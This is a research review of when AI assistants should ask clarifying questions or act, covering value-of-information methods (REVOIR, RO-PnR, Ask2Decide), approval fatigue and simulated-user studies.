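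In a separate test, the three main models, all from 2025, could ask questions during 300 office sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the curves above, both models that asked did so too late to clear up a goal. Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, but this gap may come from the quality of their questions or from other differences between the models.

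The inserted messages were always true, so the results only cover questions that get true answers. They also concern missing facts rather than false beliefs. An agent that lacks a table's name has a reason to search for it, but an agent given the wrong name does not. The value of an early question may therefore fall faster for false beliefs than these curves suggest.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate when a user should check an agent's work during a task. Each check takes the user's time, but without checks an early error spoils every later step, and the user has to find it and the agent has to repeat the work. Their program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In an experiment with 48 people and planted errors, these checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5% compared with a single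 check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

The calculation assumes that users recognise an error when they look at it. In a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials that contained one. A principal who has the wrong date would do worse, and would approve the hotel and the letter to the client at each checkpoint because both match what they believe. Checkpoints therefore protect better against the agent's errors than against the principal's.

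### What an interruption costs

The value k = 1 has to cover both answering the question and getting back to whatever the principal was doing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives a figure for the time spent answering. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions spent a total of 142 seconds doing so, or about 8 seconds per request.

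Suppose the principal would give up three hours to avoid losing the seat. If that loss is the 100 units in the flight example, one unit is 108 seconds, and an 8-second answer adds only 0.07 to k. The size of k then depends mainly on how long the principal takes to recover from the interruption. If recovery takes 3 seconds, k is 0.1 and the assistant should ask whenever p is between 0.1% and 99%. If it takes 15 minutes, k is 8.4 and the range shrinks to between 8.4% and 16%. If it took a minute or two longer, no question would be worth asking.

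Both figures are possible for some people. *Souffleur* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI system, reports a result near the low end: after an interruption of about a minute, people resumed in a median of roughly 3 seconds, nearly always on the topic they had left. A conversation is easy to resume, and someone halfway through a long calculation would need more time.

Time alone can also be a misleading measure of k. In an experiment reported in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, by Mark, Gudith and Klocke, interrupted people finished their tasks sooner than uninterrupted people, with no difference in quality, so k measured only in time would have been negative. But they made up for the interruptions by working faster, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

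An assistant can often lower k by choosing when to interrupt. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use AI agents every day about waiting for them. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, which broke up their attention. The interviewees did not want anything that popped up and demanded attention. Pu and colleagues suggest that a message may be less disruptive when the user is already waiting, and they built a side panel that shows the decisions the agent is making. Among 16 people who tried it, the panel helped some notice things they had failed to specify, but it also increased mental workload.

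For the flight, the best time to ask is probably right after the request, while the principal is still looking at the screen, because a question an hour later would interrupt something else.

### Questions that people stop reading

The thresholds treat each question separately, but asking one question can affect how the principal responds to the next. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the permission requests are probably harmless, so the 97% is weak evidence by itself. In a more informative test with 1,053 paid testers, one request partway through each session was replaced with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

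Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most such requests with automatic checks, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, if the figures were values of q for the flight, asking would be the best option at q = 0.17 only when p is between about 6% and 10%, and would never be worthwhile at q = 0.05.

The evidence over longer periods is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, and the study did not measure code quality directly. The median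 wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. If each hour of delay adds 0.5 to k, as in an earlier example, the longer wait alone would add almost 5.

Some users stop answering approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do to the files. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data in which new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users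 gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they may have replaced one kind of supervision with another rather than tired of the requests.

Because of habituation, a question that is worth asking by itself can still do harm as part of a policy. Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests like the flight cancellation, ten with a p of 20% and 90 with a p of 2%. If it asks only about the ten, with q = 0.9, it loses 3 on each of those and 2 on each of the others, for a total of 210. If q stayed at 0.9, asking about the other 90 as well would reduce the loss on each from 2 to 1.2. But if the extra questions lower q to 0.5, the loss on each of the 90 remains 2. Asking about the ten suspicious requests is also no longer worthwhile, so the assistant keeps those flights and loses 8 on each. The total rises to 260.

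It is uncertain how much q would recover if an assistant asked less. Yan compared people who had to approve every action with people who first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. The people who set rules mostly chose "ask", and they received about 11 requests, compared with 18 for the other group. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass. People who approved every action allowed 40% of these, while people with rules allowed 67% of the ones they were asked about. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because the rules determined which requests people saw, and an 11-minute session may be too short for habituation to matter much. Still, the result suggests that asking fewer questions is not enough to make people read them.

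Fatigue can also mislead an assistant that learns from past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If an assistant took 50 quick confirmations as proof that its principal never confuses dates, it would lower its estimate of p when the answers were no longer informative.

### Advice that loses its effect

Two recent models describe how an assistant should behave if people pay less attention after unhelpful advice. In *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025), a person follows the assistant's advice with probability θ. If they would have been right without it, θ falls to θ(1 − η), where η sets how quickly attention changes. If the advice prevents an error, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η. With η = 0.3, three needless pieces of advice reduce θ from 1 to 0.34. After that, someone who is right 30% of the time alone and always right when they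 follow the advice will be right only 54% of the time.

The assistant cannot observe θ, so it has to infer θ from the person's results and weigh the benefit of speaking now against the loss of attention later. In one simulation, the person alternated between familiar situations, where they never made mistakes, and unfamiliar ones. They were right 91% of the time under the best policy, which gave no advice in familiar situations, 85% when the assistant always gave advice, and 77% when it never did. When the person was right only 70% or 80% of the time even in familiar situations, constant advice was as good as any other policy.

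Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested their model on people. The model assumes that a person can tell whether they would have been right without the advice, but a principal with a false belief cannot. A principal who dismisses a correct warning about the Tuesday meeting will count it as needless until they miss the meeting, and may attend less to other warnings in the meantime.

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that good advice can do harm if people follow only some of it. In their example, a safe first move earns 0.5. A bold first move earns 1 if the right second move follows and −1 if the wrong one does. Left alone, an inexperienced user plays safe. An assistant that always recommends the best move tells them to be bold. Suppose they follow each suggestion with probability α, and otherwise play safe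 on the first move and choose at random on the second. They then earn (1 − α)/2 + α² on average, which is less than 0.5 when α is between 0 and one half. Similarly, a traveller who takes the advice to cancel a flight, but ignores the advice to book the replacement before it sells out, could end up worse off than with no advice.

Dieckow and Murena let α shrink over time in a simple simulated world and allowed the assistant to stay silent. The assistant then saved its suggestions for when they mattered most.

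## Computing the value of a question with a language model

The flight example gave the probabilities and losses, so the value of a question could be calculated directly. A working assistant has to find those numbers itself, for requests its designers never listed. Three methods from 2026 get them from a language model. Two deal with ambiguous requests, and the third, which comes closer to handling false beliefs, decides whether to question someone who has a health misconception or correct them at once.

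### Simulating the answers before asking

The agent that Dong and colleagues built needs a request, a set of possible final actions, a score for each action under each possible intent, and a price per question. At each turn it goes through four steps:

1. The language model gives each possible intent a probability, based on the conversation so far.
2. It writes a few closed questions, for example five that take a yes or no.
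3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intent would answer. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities of the intents gives the probability of each answer.
4. It adds each possible answer to the conversation in turn, estimates the intents again, and finds the expected score of the best action.

The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, if that result is positive. Otherwise it acts without asking. This method requires no training and has no threshold to tune.

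Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In a game of 20 questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it had to identify one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In a flight task, it saw five earlier choices by a traveller and predicted which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. In a shopping task, the researchers removed details from requests, so that an order for a medium red Adidas t-shirt might become "buy a t-shirt".

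The main comparison was with an agent that keeps asking until its stated confidence in its best guess passes a fixed threshold, whatever the stakes. In one diagnosis, confidence reached 90% after nine questions, and an agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped with the wrong disease. But with a reward of 10 and a 10% chance of error, further questions could still gain up to 1 unit. Dong and colleagues' agent valued its next question at 0.70, well above the 0.05 penalty for asking, so it continued and reached the right disease by the thirteenth question. In an animal game with the same penalty, it stopped after eight questions with a correct guess at 55% confidence, whereas the threshold would have required nine more.

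Those are two single games picked as illustrations. The averages do not isolate the effect of stakes, because the animal game also had many more possible answers.

Dong and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison favors the alternatives, because the researchers chose the best settings for them afterwards, separately for each penalty per question. In some of the 18 conditions, though, the agent scored slightly lower than the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.01, the agent using GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 on the two guessing games combined, while a fixed schedule of 20 questions scored 14.40. The combined score works out as the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis. On the shopping task with a penalty of 0.05, the same agent scored 0.52, while never asking scored 0.54.

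The two clear failures came when questions were expensive. The table shows Gemini's combined scores on the guessing games.

| Price per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative | Which alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | 90% confidence threshold |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | 90% confidence threshold |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Five questions every time |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | 50% confidence threshold |
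| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asking |

The agent in the last row did worse on average than one that never asks, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions. An agent that valued them correctly could not do worse on average, because it could also stay silent. A likely cause is that the agent picks the question with the highest estimated value. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is often too high. One-step lookahead cannot be the cause, since it makes an agent ask too little.

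The effect of the penalty for asking a question also depended on the model. When the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the number of questions about animals fell from 8.5 to 4.2 with Gemini, but only from 11.8 to 11.5 with GPT-4.1. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals and less so for diseases, where errors matter more.

### Counting on a later correction

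In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues present REVOIR, which also accounts for what happens after the assistant acts. If users can object to a result and get another attempt, the assistant can learn what they want by acting.

REVOIR starts by having a language model write up to five hypotheses about what the user means. The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The model then proposes five questions, plays a user with each hypothesis in mind to simulate the answers, and rates the reply it could give after each one. For comparison, it estimates the value of replying at once as

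R + (1 − w) · (R′ − c′).

Here R is the expected score of a reply now, and w is the weight of the most probable hypothesis. R′ is the expected score of a second reply after the user corrects the first, and c′ is the effort of writing that correction. The formula uses 1 − w as the chance that the user will object. If the first reply is final, the second term does not apply.

Suppose a reply now would score 0.5 on average, the leading hypothesis has a weight of 0.6, and a reply would score 0.8 once the user's meaning is clear. Suppose also that short messages carry no penalty. If the first reply is final, asking is worth 0.8 and replying is worth 0.5, so REVOIR asks. If the user can object, replying is worth 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82, so REVOIR replies at once.

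Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried this on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. GPT-4o mini simulated the user and also graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The effort of a message was 0 up to a word limit, then rose to 1 at twice the limit. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions, user can correct | User corrections | Total | Score |
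|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, 100-word limit | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 200-word limit | 3.95 | 0.544 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 3.07 | 0.562 |
| REVOIR, 400-word limit | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, 200-word limit | 5.32 | 0.540 | 5.66 | 1.25 | 6.91 | 0.577 |
| Prompted agent | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.09 | 0.568 |

When users could correct the answer, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. The total number of questions and user corrections fell at six of the seven word limits and rose at the smallest. The other methods, including a prompted agent that was told it could answer sooner and use the feedback, asked more questions when corrections were possible.

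The differences in score are small. Answering without any clarification scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the right answer scored 0.619, so there was little room to improve. With final answers, the prompted agent did about as well as REVOIR for the same number of questions. REVOIR's main advantage with this model is that it needs fewer exchanges when users can object.

The word limits also leave something out. A question within the limit costs nothing, however much it interrupts the user.

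### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model that reasons at greater length works out for itself when to ask. They ran GPT-5.4 mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. Above the "low" setting, the prompted agent asked very few questions, and its accuracy did not improve steadily. They saw similar trends in two other small models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They attribute this to the models using the additional reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether the question has another meaning.

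When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly with some reasoning, it beat every method that asked questions, including REVOIR, because it listed the actor in each version of the film. The grader did not deduct points for length. Covering several meanings is sometimes the best response to an ambiguous question, because the reader can pick the relevant answer. This approach doesn't work for an ambiguous request to cancel a flight, since an assistant can't both cancel the flight and keep it.

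### Hidden preferences in the kitchen

REVOIR's largest gains came in a text simulation of household tasks, where the agent had to prepare breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and compared their results with published results for a policy that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. Some test users also appeared in the training data or examples, and others were new.

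| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28% | 29% | 0 |
| Plain prompt | 35% | 34% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44% | 43% | 10 |
| Always asking | 52% | 51% | 22 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 35% | 33% | 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 52% | 50% | 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 59% | 56% | 2 |
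| Model told every preference | 66% | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, which put it at a disadvantage.

The rows without examples show that much of the gain comes from how the hypotheses are represented. When each hypothesis was a complete profile of the user's tastes, REVOIR did no better than a plain prompt. When it instead kept a separate probability for each preference, with the same rule for deciding when to ask, the result rose by about 17 percentage points. A correct formula therefore helps little if the hypotheses are too coarse for a question to separate them.

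The penalty for each question in this test was only 0.0005, yet REVOIR stopped after about two questions, and its result was well below the 66% possible with full knowledge. One-step lookahead would produce this pattern because it undervalues questions that are useful only in combination. Poor estimates of what each question would reveal could also produce it.

### Questioning someone with a health misconception

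*Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026) studies how an assistant should respond to a person who has posted false health information, for example about COVID-19 or influenza. After each reply, the paper's method, RO-PnR, either asks another question or gives a final correction. The assistant assumes the post is false, so it has no p to estimate. It asks questions to learn why the person believes the claim and what kind of explanation would suit them.

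The rule is to ask if

R_future − R_now > c · n,

where R_now is the quality of the correction the assistant could give now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R_future is the quality it expects to reach after asking. The number of questions so far is n, and c is 0.01 in the main experiments. After three questions, another one has to improve the correction by more than 0.03. The constant k in the flight example has no such increase, although the evidence on habituation suggests that later questions do cost more.

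Song and colleagues trained three small models to follow the RO-PnR rule, so RO-PnR does not calculate these quantities during a conversation. For each post and type of user, they generated several conversations, scored the correction the assistant could give at each point, and compared that score with the outcome if it asked again. The models could therefore learn that a question can help several turns later. Utility, defined as quality minus a penalty for asking, fell from 0.71 to 0.60 when Song and colleagues counted only the gain from the next reply.

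The training data follows the rule except that it scores each question by its best continuation instead of the expected quality after asking. Suppose three continuations score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and an immediate correction scores 0.72. The model learns to ask because the best continuation scores higher than the correction, even though the average continuation, at 0.70, scores lower.

When Song and colleagues set no penalty for asking questions, conversations grew to almost six turns and utility dropped to 0.51, below the 0.56 of a method that never asks. Overestimating the value of questions may explain the drop, because removing the penalty should not harm an assistant that judges their value correctly. With a small penalty the problem disappeared, perhaps because the penalty offset the overestimates.

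GPT-4o mini played the users. Each had one of three levels of health literacy and one of three levels of commitment to the false belief (strong, hesitant or open). The assistant could not see these levels. Another language model judged the quality of each correction by averaging three ratings: how well its framing suited the user, how understandable its evidence was, and how useful its advice was.

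Song and colleagues state that RO-PnR had the highest overall utility for every combination of dataset and model, but their results contain an exception. The table compares RO-PnR with an alternative that asks questions until it is confident that it understands the user.

| Dataset | Model | RO-PnR utility | Turns | Confidence rule utility | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterHealth | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 1.3 |
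| CounterHealth | Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 3.6 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| CounterHealth | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.72 | 3.6 | 0.71 | 1.9 |
| MisinfoCorrect | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 3.6 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| MisinfoCorrect | Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 3.5 | 0.58 | 1.1 |
| MisinfoCorrect | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.73 | 3.6 | 0.62 | 1.4 |
| PUBHEALTH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| PUBHEALTH | Qwen3 8B | 0.73 | 3.8 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| PUBHEALTH | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.73 | 3.6 | 0.74 | 2.0 |

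On PUBHEALTH with Gemma, the confidence rule scored slightly higher than RO-PnR and used little more than half as many turns. On CounterHealth, it scored 0.01 lower with Gemma and 0.02 lower with Llama. It did much worse on MisinfoCorrect, where it usually stopped too soon, so RO-PnR was more dependable. The method closest to RO-PnR overall was a model trained to imitate the best conversations without the reward for good decisions. It scored 0.69 to 0.72, and RO-PnR scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher.

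The utility measure favours long conversations, because it subtracts only about 0.01 from the quality score even after five turns. If it subtracted 0.01 for each turn, the confidence rule with Gemma would also lead on CounterHealth, by about 0.69 to 0.68. With either penalty, the confidence rule with Gemma did better than RO-PnR for users with the lowest health literacy on two of the three datasets (0.70 against 0.65, and 0.72 against 0.67). Song and colleagues identify this group as one that benefits most from their method.

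Utility also leaves out factual accuracy. With Gemma on PUBHEALTH, 14% of RO-PnR's corrections contained a factual error, compared with 6% for the confidence rule and 1% for a method that always asks a set number of questions. With Llama, training reduced errors instead. An error in a correction is a serious failure because it may replace one false belief with another.

The three ratings also don't measure whether the user stopped believing the claim. Six participants compared RO-PnR's corrections with those of the method that asks a set number of questions, and chose RO-PnR's about 80% of the time. The exception was the only participant strongly committed to false health claims, who found the other method's corrections easier to follow and less confrontational. One person is weak evidence, but the method matters most for users like this one.

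### What changes when the principal is mistaken

All three methods rely on a model's estimates of what people mean, how they will answer and how good the result will be. If REVOIR were applied to the flight request without changes, its estimates would be wrong in three places.

The first is the probability of a mistake. REVOIR's scores reflect how well a hypothesis fits the conversation, not how common it is. The request "Cancel my Tuesday flight, the meeting has moved to Thursday" fits equally well whether the principal is right or has confused two meetings. If both hypotheses scored 10, p would be 50%, although mistakes of this kind are rare. The scale also makes small probabilities awkward to express. With two hypotheses, giving one a weight of 1% requires scoring it about 0.1 when the other scores 10.

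REVOIR and the agent built by Dong and colleagues both simulate answers by predicting what a user with a given intent would say. If the intent is "keep the flight, because the meeting is on Tuesday", the simulated user will always answer no to "Are you sure you want to cancel?", which amounts to assuming that q is 1.

At p = 0.2, the assistant would therefore ask and obey the answer, even if q is really 0.5 and keeping the flight without asking would be better. It would also see no advantage in mentioning the calendar entry, because the question would seem to work perfectly with or without it.

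The estimate of user corrections has the same flaw. REVOIR takes 1 − w as the chance of an objection, which assumes that users object whenever the leading hypothesis is wrong. Suppose that undoing a cancellation incurs a loss of 2. At p = 0.2, the assistant would expect cancelling to lose 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the loss of 1 from asking, and would cancel at once. If only three in ten mistaken principals discover the error in time, the expected loss is 0.2 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 2), or about 14.

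A designer could fix these problems within the same framework. Each hypothesis would pair a goal with a belief, and the model would simulate answers and objections based on that belief. A principal who wants to attend but believes the meeting is on Thursday would then confirm the cancellation in some of the simulations, and q would be below 1. The weights would also need a prior.

The assistant would also need the option of overriding a request. Dong and colleagues' agent and REVOIR choose only between asking and acting on their best interpretation of the request. RO-PnR can correct a belief, but it receives no request that it could override. In none of the experiments does an assistant have to decide whether to depart from an instruction it understands perfectly, so they don't measure how often such an assistant would wrongly override a sound request.

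### How far simulated users can be trusted

The main results for all three methods come from simulated conversations. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked part of their simulation by showing people 89 conversations and asking whether the last answer would have satisfied them. People and the simulated user agreed in 72 cases. But people rejected 15 answers and the simulated user rejected 18, with only eight rejected by both. The people read a description of what the user had meant, so the check did not cover users who are wrong about something.

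REVOIR did perform well in a test where the simulated user gave an inattentive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess", a fifth of the time. REVOIR was given no information about these replies in advance, but when answers were final, it still had the highest accuracy of the methods tested. However, an evasive reply is easier to recognise as uninformative than a mistaken principal's confident "yes".

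A larger comparison with real people suggests that simulated users make an assistant's work too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users carried out the same 165 customer-service tasks, including flight changes and cancellations, with an AI agent. The agent succeeded more often with the simulated users, who were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. GPT-4o mini, which played the users for RO-PnR and for REVOIR's ambiguous questions, scored 72.1.

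*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a similar problem with tone: simulated users are too wordy and polite, though giving them a user profile helps. RO-PnR's simulated users had profiles, and three human raters gave them an average of 3.9 out of 5 for matching the assigned literacy and commitment. The match matters more for RO-PnR than for the other two methods because RO-PnR learned its policy from these users, so unrealistic users affect the assistant's behaviour as well as its test scores. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), most work that trains assistants with simulated users uses role-playing language models.

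Simulating a user with a false belief raises a more specific worry, because the language model has learned the facts that the user is supposed to have wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) takes real conversations in which an assistant challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compares the user's next message with one written by a simulator. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

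The simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a language model judged to be incorrect, 12% of real users objected, but the simulator objected 58% of the time. In 10 of 20 such conversations, the simulator corrected the claim it was supposed to hold, which no real user did in any of the 20. When the assistant correctly challenged a claim, the simulator objected about as often as people did (21% against 19%).

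This affects the flight example unevenly. A simulated principal may object to "Your calendar still shows the meeting on Tuesday" roughly as often as a real one would. But it is much too likely to notice the mistake when the assistant goes along with it, as in "The meeting has moved, so shall I cancel?" Simulations would therefore make a poor question look better than it is. If q were 58% in simulation and 12% in reality, with p = 5%, that question would appear to have a net value of 1.9 when its real net value was −0.4.

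The size of the problem depends on the simulator. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to challenges and endorsements more like people do, but both pushed back much more often overall. Telling the GPT-6 simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew reduced how often it objected to endorsed errors from 57% to 41%, still far above the human rate. The figures on correct and incorrect claims come from an exploratory analysis that used language models as judges.

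A direct estimate of q requires people who really are mistaken, so replacing the simulator with paid participants would not be enough. Zhou and colleagues' participants played customers from written instructions, so they knew what they were supposed to want and had no false belief of their own about the task. Soares and colleagues created a real mistake by giving a player a key with two markers swapped. For the flight, an experimenter could let participants read an email that moves a meeting, hide the later one that moves it back, and count how many still confirm the cancellation after each version of the question.

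## How people and current assistants choose between asking and acting

The methods in the previous section calculate whether a question is worth asking. People and most assistants choose without an explicit calculation, so only experiments can show whether their choices follow the same pattern. Under those thresholds, they should ask more often as an error becomes more likely and as it becomes more harmful, and each effect should depend on the other. For example, uncertainty is no reason to ask if an error would do no harm.

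### How people decide

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 125 people read scenes such as a customer walking into a bar and asking, "What drinks do you have?" Participants could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The scenes varied in whether customers almost certainly preferred one category or were equally likely to prefer either. Each category had two or four drinks, so a full list took more effort in some scenes.

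When the full list was long, people asked more often if they were unsure what the customer preferred. When it was short, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, because unsure people tended to list everything instead. This is the predicted interaction, since an answer that takes little effort and covers every case makes a question unnecessary.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the pattern with expected regret, which is the value of a perfect answer under another name. A reply that fits the customer's wish is worth 1, a reply that misses it is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the effort of listing. If ε is the chance that the customer wants the less likely category, the best reply without asking has an expected regret of ε or δ, whichever is smaller. The probability of asking is then

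P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ · (regret − c))),

where c is the regret at which people ask half the time and τ sets how sharply they respond to it. The average fitted values are τ = 3.6 and c = 0.18, which give these predictions:

| | Short list (δ = 0.11) | Long list (δ = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| One category almost certain (ε = 0.17) | Regret 0.11, ask 44% | Regret 0.17, ask 49% |
| Both about equally likely (ε = 0.49) | Regret 0.11, ask 44% | Regret 0.32, ask 62% |

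The model predicted people's choices significantly better than versions that ignored either effort or uncertainty. But the fitted curve is much flatter than the step a threshold rule would produce. An ideal decision maker with c = 0.18 would never ask at a regret of 0.17 and always ask at 0.19, while the fitted chance of asking rises only from 49% to 51%. Extrapolated to a regret of zero, the curve still gives a 34% chance of asking. People seem to choose the better option more often as its advantage grows, rather than switching to it at a fixed point.

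In the second experiment, 118 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond to an instruction in various ways. In one scene, a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In other scenes a wrong guess was more harmful, because it could mean, for example, breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People rated themselves 20 points more likely to ask a clarifying question when there was some uncertainty than when there was none. Further uncertainty didn't change that rating, but it made people less willing to act. More harmful errors raised the rating for asking by only 4 or 5 points.

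Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and the seriousness of a mistake interacted in both experiments, but the second experiment gives little support for this. Some uncertainty raised the rating of a question by 21 points when mistakes were serious and by 19 when they were minor, a difference well within the margin of error. People also seemed keener to ask than they should be according to the theory. They favoured asking even though opening the wrong cabinet wastes a second or two, about as long as a question takes.

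People may have asked at the same rate as uncertainty grew further because they ask whenever they are unsure at all, but the same pattern would appear if they asked only when the chance of error passed a threshold. A guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three, both far above the 1% chance of error at which the assistant in the flight example should start asking. The experiment did not test small chances of error, where the two explanations would predict different behavior.

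### Finding out which facts matter

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used an optimisation program to measure the worth of each question an assistant could ask. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or rostering nurses. The language model receives a request and incomplete records, and can learn further facts only by asking an operator. A plan's loss ranges from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out.

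The worth of a fact is the loss that even the safest plan might incur if the planner does not know whether the fact holds:

worth = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not).

In one task, two vans collect passengers. The operator knows that the first van must return by 10:00, which changes the best route. The second van must return by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best route. The benchmark includes many facts like the second deadline to test whether a model asks only about what matters or asks about everything.

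A fact can change the outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. Other facts matter only in combination. A 25-minute limit on van rides is worth 0 to a planner who knows only the records and 0.141 to one who knows all the other facts. An assistant that evaluates questions one at a time would see no reason to ask about the limit at first.

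Unlike the value of information used for the flight, this measure considers the worst case and ignores probabilities. For the flight, it would be 10 at any p, since keeping the seat can lose at most 10, whereas the value of information is 8 at p = 0.2 and 0.5 at p = 0.005. Ask2Decide can therefore show whether a model asks about facts that could change the plan, but not whether it gives the right weight to how likely they are.

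| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan | First plans nobody could carry out | Loss if told everything | Asked about facts that mattered | Asked about look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 58% | 0.03 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 79% | 0.06 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 81% | 0.26 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 98% | 0.17 | 2% | 0% |

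All four models planned far better when they had every fact from the start, so most of the loss came from missing information. GLM-5.3 Flash failed because it asked almost no questions. The other three asked about facts that mattered only slightly more often than about look-alikes that didn't. On the 17 large tasks in the main set, this difference nearly disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task there and covered 24% of the facts that mattered and 21% of the look-alikes.

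The models also stopped asking questions too early. Questions carried no penalty up to a limit of 15 operator messages, and the instructions told the models to ask before planning because the first plan would count. An assistant that valued questions correctly would have used most of the limit. Models can also ask too late. Those that Gulati and colleagues studied asked about halfway through their tasks, when clarifying a goal was no longer much use.

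The loss with full information shows how well a model plans with facts it has from the start, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still lost 0.59 on the large tasks. Tang and colleagues did not separately measure how often a model misused an answer, so if a model learned a fact in conversation and then left it out of its plan, the resulting loss would count as a loss from missing information.

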